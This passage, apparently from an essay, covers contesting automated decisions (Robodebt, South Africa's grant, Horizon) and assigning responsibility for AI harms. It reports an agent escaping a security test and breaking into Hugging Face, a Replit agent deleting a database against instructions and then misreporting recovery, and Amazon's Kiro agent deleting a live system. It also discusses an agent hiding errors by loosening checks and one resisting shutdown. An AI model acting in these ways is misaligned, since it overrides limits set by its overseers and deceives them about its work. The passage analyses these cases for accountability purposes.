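All three explanations are correct, but the refusal may still be wrong. Suppose one of the missed payments belongs to someone with the same name. The applicant's score should then have been 45, and the lender should have approved the loan. A letter that mentions the missed payments might help the applicant find the mistake. A letter that mentions only income would be just as accurate, but the applicant would probably conclude that they needed to earn another €1,500 a month.

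Now suppose the file is accurate but the rule is wrong. Most of the district's defaults followed the closure of one large employer ten years ago, and residents now repay as reliably as anyone else. The explanation correctly states the effect of living there but doesn't justify the penalty. The formula may also leave out something important. It ignores savings, for example, so if the applicant has €20,000 saved, no counterfactual explanation will mention it.

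An explanation's usefulness also depends on what the applicant wants to do. Huang and Grote distinguish *recourse*, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from *contestability*, which gives a person grounds for asking an organisation to revoke a past decision. Advice on recourse is based on the assumption that the refusal was correct, and it covers things the person can change, such as income. Someone contesting a decision often needs to know about facts they can't easily change, such as race or age, because the lender may not be allowed to use them. One explanation is unlikely to serve both purposes, and a lender that chooses which to send has a reason to prefer the one about recourse, which doesn't help the applicant challenge the refusal.

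Testing the suspicious facts one at a time isn't enough either. A hiring model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With two such facts there are three combinations of changes to test, and each further fact roughly doubles the number.

### What explanation methods can reveal

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that common explanation methods can't prove that a particular decision was wrong. An explanation can conflict with common sense, for instance by showing that a model treats two nearly identical people differently. Even if common sense is right, the conflict proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case.

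| Method | What it provides | A suspicious result | What the result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | A similar case with the opposite outcome | An applicant who earns €10 more gets the loan | One of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the other applicant's |
| LIME | A simple linear formula that approximates the model near the person's data | Asking for a larger loan improves the applicant's chances | An estimate nearby is wrong, perhaps by too little to change any decision |
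| Anchors | A few facts that almost always lead to the same decision nearby | Living in one district leads to refusal, even with a salary that should be enough for approval | A decision nearby is wrong, but perhaps not this one |

Freiesleben and colleagues prove these results under stated conditions. They argue that in practice most models make errors somewhere, so we learn little about a particular decision by finding an error near it.

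They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. An applicant might show that the lender used a wrong fact and that correcting it changes the result, as with the other person's missed payment. Or someone might produce important evidence that the model ignored, such as earlier drafts and the document's version history when a student is accused of cheating.

The remaining kind of evidence is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve. If the correct answer is to approve, 60 models are wrong. If it is to refuse, 40 are wrong. So, whatever the correct answer is:

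share of models that are wrong ≥ min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4

Unless the lender has reason to trust its chosen model more than the other 99, its decision has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Agreement among all 100 models would prove much less, because they could all make the same mistake if the applicant's file contained an error.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge each decision by the decision-maker's own principles. This makes it hard for a lender to dismiss a successful challenge, but it doesn't help an applicant who thinks the lender's principles are unjust.

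Huang and Grote offer a partial defence of counterfactual explanations. They set a lower standard, under which information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. If an applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, they have grounds to demand a review, even if race wasn't the main reason for the rejection.

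They also discuss Kyle Behm, who was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. His case depended on the claim that he would have got interviews with better test results, but he also needed to show that his results reflected his bipolar disorder and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his previous jobs supported the last point. Another applicant with the same results and explanation might have had no such reports.

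The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because one is about the grounds for reversing a decision and the other is about the grounds for reviewing it. Huang and Grote accept that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data. Both papers recommend letting people change the model's inputs and see the result, so the loan applicant could enter one missed payment and see the decision change. A platform would have to limit the number of tests, since dishonest drivers could use them to work out its fraud rule.

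The lower standard seems fairer for most appeals. The organisation usually holds the evidence needed to prove an error, so requiring people to prove one before a review would block many good appeals.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits, and it put the burden on them to prove they didn't owe it. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. If someone didn't supply fortnightly figures, the software spread the total evenly across the period. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported and treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment.

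Suppose a person earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when they received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. They reported everything correctly and were entitled to every payment. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, they seem to have been entitled to only:

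500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight

If the person spent 13 fortnights on the benefit, the software would calculate a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although they owed nothing. (These figures are invented.) Even a letter that set out the arithmetic would not have justified the debt, because an average doesn't show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. Recipients often had to look for payslips several years old to show that they didn't owe the money, because the government raised debts without proving them first.

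From 2017, some people won appeals because members of the tribunal that heard welfare cases ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge those rulings in court, but it kept using the method on other people. In November 2019, it conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

The Federal Court approved a settlement with the scheme's victims in June 2021. It found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation and legal costs. In 2023 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, called Robodebt "crude and cruel". The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation in September 2025.

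### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa used automation to decide who would receive its Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant began in May 2020 and pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income and no other grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes the system and the court case about it.

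Regulations passed in April 2022 required people to apply online and made the results of automated checks final in many cases. Software searched applicants' bank accounts and government databases for income. One test was whether an applicant had received any deposit, which might have been a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. Applicants could appeal only online, which made appealing difficult for anyone who had struggled with the online application.

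The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. The fall doesn't show how many refusals were mistaken, since some people's circumstances may have improved. But the gap between recipients and the target group was so large that the government should have checked a sample of the people it had refused.

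The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, began a legal challenge with the campaign group #PayTheGrants in July 2023. In January 2025, the High Court agreed that the system had unfairly denied help to people who were legally entitled to it. The court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

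### Reading appeal figures

An agency can make a poor system look accurate by counting only successful appeals as errors. Suppose its software refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them appeal, and 200 win. The agency could announce that only 2% of its refusals were wrong. But if it rechecked a random sample of the 9,500 refusals that weren't appealed, it might find that 10% of those were wrong too.

| Group | People | Wrong refusals |
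|---|---|---|
| Appealed and won | 200 | 200 |
| Appealed and lost | 300 | Unknown, counted here as 0 |
| Did not appeal | 9,500 | About 950 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **About 1,150** |

The error rate is about 11.5%, nearly six times the announced figure, and the appeals exposed only 17% of the errors. The true rate may be higher, because some of the 300 people who lost their appeals may have been right.

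The success rate of appeals can overstate how often an agency is wrong. If people win 200 of 500 appeals, the agency shouldn't assume that 40% of all its refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A small number of appeals also doesn't show that people are satisfied. They may not know that they can appeal, or may have given up. Drivers who never contest a suspension may have moved to another app.

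The random check doesn't have to be large. If the agency rechecked 300 cases and found 30 errors, a standard calculation would put the error rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%. That means roughly 630 to 1,270 wrong refusals among the people who didn't appeal, and even the lower figure is three times the number found through appeals.

Rerunning the software on the same bank records would only repeat its mistakes, so the people doing the recheck should contact everyone in the sample and ask for the evidence a well-prepared appellant would have sent.

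When an appeal succeeds, the agency should also find out who else the same fault affected. A mistaken identity may affect only one person, but a rule that counts loans as income affects every applicant who has borrowed money. The agency can search its records for those people and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

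## Investigating harm and assigning responsibility

An agency that has corrected every case affected by a fault must still find out how the fault arose and who should answer for it. The factory would face the same questions if the conveyor restarted during a pause and crushed an operator's hand. An investigator would reconstruct what happened, identify the causes, ask who could have prevented the injury, and then decide who must explain it, remedy the harm or pay.

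### Reconstructing events

Agents can do a lot before anyone notices. In July 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI security test escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

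An investigator can't rely on the agent's own account. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a Replit coding agent that wiped a database in 2025 despite an instruction not to touch it. When its user, Jason Lemkin, asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually. For the conveyor, the investigator should start with the controller's record of belt movements and treat the planner's explanation as a claim to check.

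### The Post Office Horizon convictions

British courts trusted software far too readily in the Horizon scandal. Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches, reported shortfalls that didn't exist. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly relied on its data to convict more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

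Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the system was working properly. Parliament then repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, as the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* recounts. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, points out that this makes it difficult to dispute what a computer recorded. Post Office subpostmasters, for example, needed evidence of faults in a system they couldn't inspect.

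Even a fairly reliable system can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal in a year, and the software correctly shows a shortfall for each of them. If it also shows a false shortfall at 1% of the other 9,950 branches, about 100 honest people will seem to owe money. Two-thirds of the shortfalls are then false, although the software is right about 99% of the branches. (These figures are invented.)

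The legal presumption that computers are reliable wasn't the only cause of the subpostmasters' convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption, though it may have shifted the burden of proof in practice. The government's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* also attributes the convictions to failures to examine and disclose evidence.

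Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024, but some cases remain. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported delays in reviewing about 100 prosecutions brought by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP).

Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. When the House of Lords debated a revised version on 10 March, the Conservative spokesman, Lord Keen, said the presumption clearly needed to be removed. Peers also discussed changing the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, but Lord Arbuthnot complained that this would leave the presumption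 in place. The presumption was still law at the time of that debate.

The ministry worries that trials would be delayed if prosecutors had to prove that every device works. Lord Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions for computer evidence, and their criminal courts still function. A court could also limit the delay by demanding detailed proof only where the defendant disputes the record. The defendant would then need access to information about the system's known faults, or they would have little basis for a dispute.

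### What counts as a cause

Once investigators know the order of events, they can apply a simple test to each possible cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. This test works badly when there were more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, removing any one vote would not change the result, so by this test no voter caused the victory.

The but-for test also fails when one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss in *Responsibility and Blame*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

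Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causation* handles both examples. It allows the investigator to change other facts before applying the test. If five other voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive, so each vote was a cause. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause too. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the definition also requires a cause to work through what actually happened, and his rock never hit the bottle.

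Suppose the planner sends a restart command and a faulty timer sends a second one 20 milliseconds later. Either command alone would have started the belt, but the planner's arrived first, so it was the actual cause. The investigator needs accurate timestamps from the controller to establish the order.

The answer also depends on which facts the investigator puts in the model. If a model of the bottle example records only who threw a rock, and not whose rock hit, both throws count as causes. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that causal claims hold only relative to a model, and consider this an advantage. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock examine the choice of model and accept that it makes findings of causation partly subjective. Leaving out a fact can decide a case. If a model of a missing £10,000 doesn't include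 the possibility of a software error, the subpostmaster is the only possible cause left.

### Degrees of responsibility

Every one of the 11 voters is a cause, but each seems to matter less than a voter in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern measure the difference with a *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. In the 6–5 election, *k* is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. In an 11–0 election, five other votes must change, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0.

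Suppose a software check and a human monitor both fail before a conveyor injures someone. On a level conveyor, either one alone could have kept the belt still. On a steep one, the belt will move unless the software cuts the power and the monitor also applies a clamp.

| Conveyor | What would have prevented the injury | Other changes needed (*k*) | Score for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | A working check or an attentive monitor | 0 | 1 |
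| Steep | A working check and an attentive monitor | 1 | 1/2 |

On the level conveyor, the injury happened only because both failures occurred, so correcting either would have prevented it. On the steep one, either failure alone would have caused the injury, so preventing it would have required correcting both. The scores don't have a fixed total (they add up to 2 for the level conveyor), so a court couldn't use them directly as shares of a bill.

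Responsibility scores can also make a badly built machine look better. If a conveyor has ten separate defects and any one of them would have caused the injury, each defect scores only 1/10. When one manufacturer is responsible for all ten, the investigator should count its carelessness as a single factor, which scores 1.

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), Baier, Funke and Majumdar identify another weakness of the formula. It considers only the shortest route to making a factor decisive and ignores how many such routes there are. Suppose a wiring fault would start the belt by itself, while a planner's mistake would start it only if the gateway also failed. If all three happen together, each scores 1/2, although the wiring fault needed no help. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors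 could be added. This gives the wiring fault 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, which seems closer to the truth.

### Why a causal share is not blame

In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But all ten knew the same facts and did the same thing, so it would be odd to blame only one.

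They therefore define a person's *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility the person could have expected, given what they knew. Each marksman had a one in ten chance of holding the loaded rifle, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may be fully responsible in the causal sense but blameless if the danger was unknown, though a court might ask what the doctor should have known.

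The same calculation applies to a supervisor who approves the restart. Suppose the approval would be decisive if someone were in the cell, and the supervisor reasonably believes there is a 1% chance of that. The degree of blame is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. If the supervisor ignored a warning that should have raised the estimate to 50%, the degree of blame is 0.5.

But a low figure isn't an excuse, because even a 1% chance of crushing somebody's hand is far too high if a phone call could have ruled it out. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people assign responsibility, but that doesn't show that people assign it fairly. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern,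 2014) discusses how people's judgments of cause depend on what they consider normal. If operators at a plant routinely ignore a warning light, an investigator may overlook that habit because everyone is used to it.

### Questioning a car's program

A person can tell a court what they would have done if the facts had been different. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called soid that can be used to answer the same kind of question about a program. In their simulated crash, a self-driving car detects another car signalling a right turn and enters a junction without the right of way. The other car drives straight on, and they collide.

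Researchers trained three versions of a car's decision model. The "standard" version lost many points for crashing, the "impatient" one gained points only for speed, and the "pathological" one gained points for crashing. All three moved into the junction. The same plausible explanation would fit both the standard and pathological cars, since each could expect that going straight would probably not cause a crash. The investigator therefore asks what each car would have done in situations that didn't happen.

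| Would the car ever have waited if... | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| the other car's signal had been different? | Yes | No | No |
| the other car's position could have been different too? | Yes | No | Yes |

To answer, soid runs the program with ranges of values in place of the recorded ones and turns each path through the code into a logical formula. Another program then either finds a situation that fits the question or proves that none exists. A "no" therefore covers every situation in the range, not only the one a test drive would cover. Judson and colleagues proved that their formulas correctly express the questions, provided that the tool has represented the program correctly. Most answers took less than 20 seconds, but those that allowed a range of positions took two to five minutes.

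The answers clearly distinguish the three cars, but they don't quite prove that the pathological car was waiting for a chance to crash. A better test would be to ask whether that car would wait if it arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn. Judson and colleagues propose this question, but the tests they report cover a broader range of situations.

The tool examines the whole program, so it can also help with mistakes outside the trained model. In the other example, software calculates a person's body mass index from pounds and inches as though they were kilograms and metres, then classifies the person as low risk. The model that judges the risk works correctly, so an investigator who examined only that model would miss the error.

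The investigator needs the program itself and accurate logs, which a company may refuse to hand over. The program must also behave the same way each time, and soid doesn't yet support deep neural networks. The investigator couldn't use soid on the factory's language-model planner, but might be able to use it on the ordinary code in the gateway. The tool also shows only what the car would have decided, not whether the other driver would then have avoided the crash. The investigator still has to choose the questions and judge who was at fault.

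### Why the control structure allowed the harm

These answers would not explain why a company released a car that it had rewarded for crashing. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, also developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method for investigating accidents. The investigator draws the control structure, including managers and regulators, and asks what each part should have prevented, what information it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.

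According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon engineers assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in December 2025, and it deleted and rebuilt a live system. Customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions were too broad. But Amazon also had a rule that two people must approve such changes, and it had not extended that rule to agents.

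If either narrower permissions or a second approval would have prevented the outage, each failure scores 1. Amazon's explanation was therefore true but incomplete. An investigator who stopped at that explanation would recommend correcting one engineer's permissions. An investigator who also asked why the approval rule didn't cover agents would be led to the managers who could protect every other system too.

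DeBardeleben makes a similar point about the Hugging Face break-in and objects to the idea that the model "went rogue". OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. The agent continued its task. A better-behaved model might have stopped, but OpenAI also controlled the conditions that let a test affect another company.

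Chin and colleagues add that each part of an organisation can pursue its own goal and still undermine the goal of the whole. If the plant rewards the planner's engineers for fewer idle minutes and the safety team for fewer injuries, each team may do its job well while the planner restarts the belt too readily. An investigator who examines only the planner's code won't find that the two teams' incentives conflict.

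A broad inquiry can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The more engineers, managers, suppliers and regulators it covers, the easier it is for each to blame another.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Medsker and Virmani credit the phrase "the problem of many hands" to the political scientist Dennis Thompson, who used it in 1980 to write about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One team may write the conveyor's planner, another its gateway, and a third the model they both use, while the manufacturer decides how to connect them.

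Having many contributors doesn't always dilute responsibility. If any one of ten engineers could have prevented the injury by reporting a fault, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Their degrees are lower only if several of them had to act together to prevent it. In that case, a manager who could have ordered them all to act may still have a degree of 1.

The *responsibility gap*, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004, is a different problem. Machines that learn can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users can predict or control. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze explains that on a standard philosophical view, people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. If nobody approved the planner's restart and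 nobody could have predicted it, no person seems to meet either condition, and the planner isn't a moral agent.

One reply is that the company accepted the risk when it chose to use the system. As Judson and colleagues put it, "With reward comes responsibility." This works well for the conveyor. The manufacturer only had to realise that an unpredictable planner might restart the belt at a bad moment, even if it couldn't predict this particular restart, and it could have added a check. The reply is weaker if a supplier hid the danger or if careful testing gave no hint of it. It also makes the company responsible for taking a risk rather than for this injury, so two factories that took the same risk would deserve the same blame even if only one hurt someone.

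Another reply is strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Nissenbaum proposed it for software developers, by analogy with makers of hazardous materials. Because nobody has to prove control or knowledge, it closes the gap for compensation, but it doesn't settle who is to blame.

The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Medsker and Virmani note, but its 2024 product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove fault, but they must show that a defect caused an injury, property damage or data loss. An injured operator could use these rules, but a suspended driver who lost only income could not.

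Goetze thinks legal liability is only a partial solution and compares developers to parents. Parents may not be to blame for what a child does, but others expect them to apologise, explain and help repair the damage. Developers and the companies that use their software should do the same, and should replace a system they can't explain. This is a sensible standard for a conscientious company, but there must also be a forum that can compel companies that are unwilling to meet it.

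Given these replies, the responsibility gap looks fairly small. Somebody can nearly always be made to pay, and somebody usually chose to take the risk. Nobody is to blame when a careful company causes a harm it had no reason to expect, but that can happen with ordinary machines too.

### Whether an AI agent can answer for itself

People often behave carefully because they know a bad decision could cost them their job. DeBardeleben argues that an AI agent has no such stake. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off, but it has no career to protect, and prison can't deter it. The consequences fall on the people around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

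Suppose an AI agent has to fix a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a check that would have revealed an error. A scientist who did this would know that colleagues might find out. The agent might predict that the change would hide the problem and still make it, because it wouldn't have to live with the consequences.

DeBardeleben accepts much of the objection that nobody tries to deter autopilots or medical devices either, and that the law holds their makers and users liable. But DeBardeleben says that liability affects what an agent does only if the company turns it into controls beforehand. The part of the system that proposes an action should not be the only part that approves and audits it. In the conveyor case, the threat of a fine would work by persuading the manufacturer to install an independent check.

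Cranefield and Oren are more ambitious and want agents that can give accounts to a forum and demand them from other agents. An agent could keep the information it might need to answer questions. It could then point to circumstances outside its control, and the forum could give it a new plan.

They also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it might face sanctions, and this is where they differ most from DeBardeleben. Designers could make an agent try to avoid sanctions, which might lead it to act more carefully. But DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in keeping its powers might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown. Deterrence would help only if sanctions were reliable and gave the agent no new reason to evade control.

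The safer parts of Cranefield and Oren's proposal, such as answering questions and accepting corrections, don't require deterrence. An agent's answers still need checking against independent records, as the Replit case shows. A company also should not be able to avoid questions by having its agent answer them.

### How courts divide liability

Air Canada tried to shift responsibility to its chatbot, which had given a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about discounted bereavement fares. The airline refused to honour the advice, and Medsker and Virmani report that it called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. The case was unusually simple because it involved one company, one victim and one clear mistake.

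In *Benavides v. Tesla*, decided in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a 2019 crash. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, dropped a phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

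The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

If either an attentive driver or a limit on where Autopilot worked would have prevented the crash, both the driver and Tesla would have a degree of responsibility of 1. The jury instead used percentages to divide the cost between parties who were both at fault. Punitive damages made Tesla's bill far larger than its share of the losses.

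Money is only one of several remedies. Cranefield and Oren cite a classification that includes correcting the error, compensating the victim, punishing those responsible and preventing the harm from happening again. Different parties may owe different remedies, and providing one doesn't automatically bring the others.

| Remedy | An injured conveyor operator | A wrongly suspended driver |
|---|---|---|
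| Explanation | The manufacturer explains why the belt moved, with evidence from the planner's supplier | The platform explains the suspension, with evidence from the vendor of its fraud model |
| Correction | The manufacturer arranges treatment and suitable work | The platform restores the account and clears the driver's record |
| Compensation | The manufacturer or its insurer pays, and may recover part of the cost from the supplier | The platform pays the lost earnings |
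| Punishment | A regulator or court fines a company that ignored a known danger | A regulator fines a platform that broke the law |
| Prevention | Engineers add a check to the machine controller | The platform adds road closures to its data and rechecks similar suspensions |
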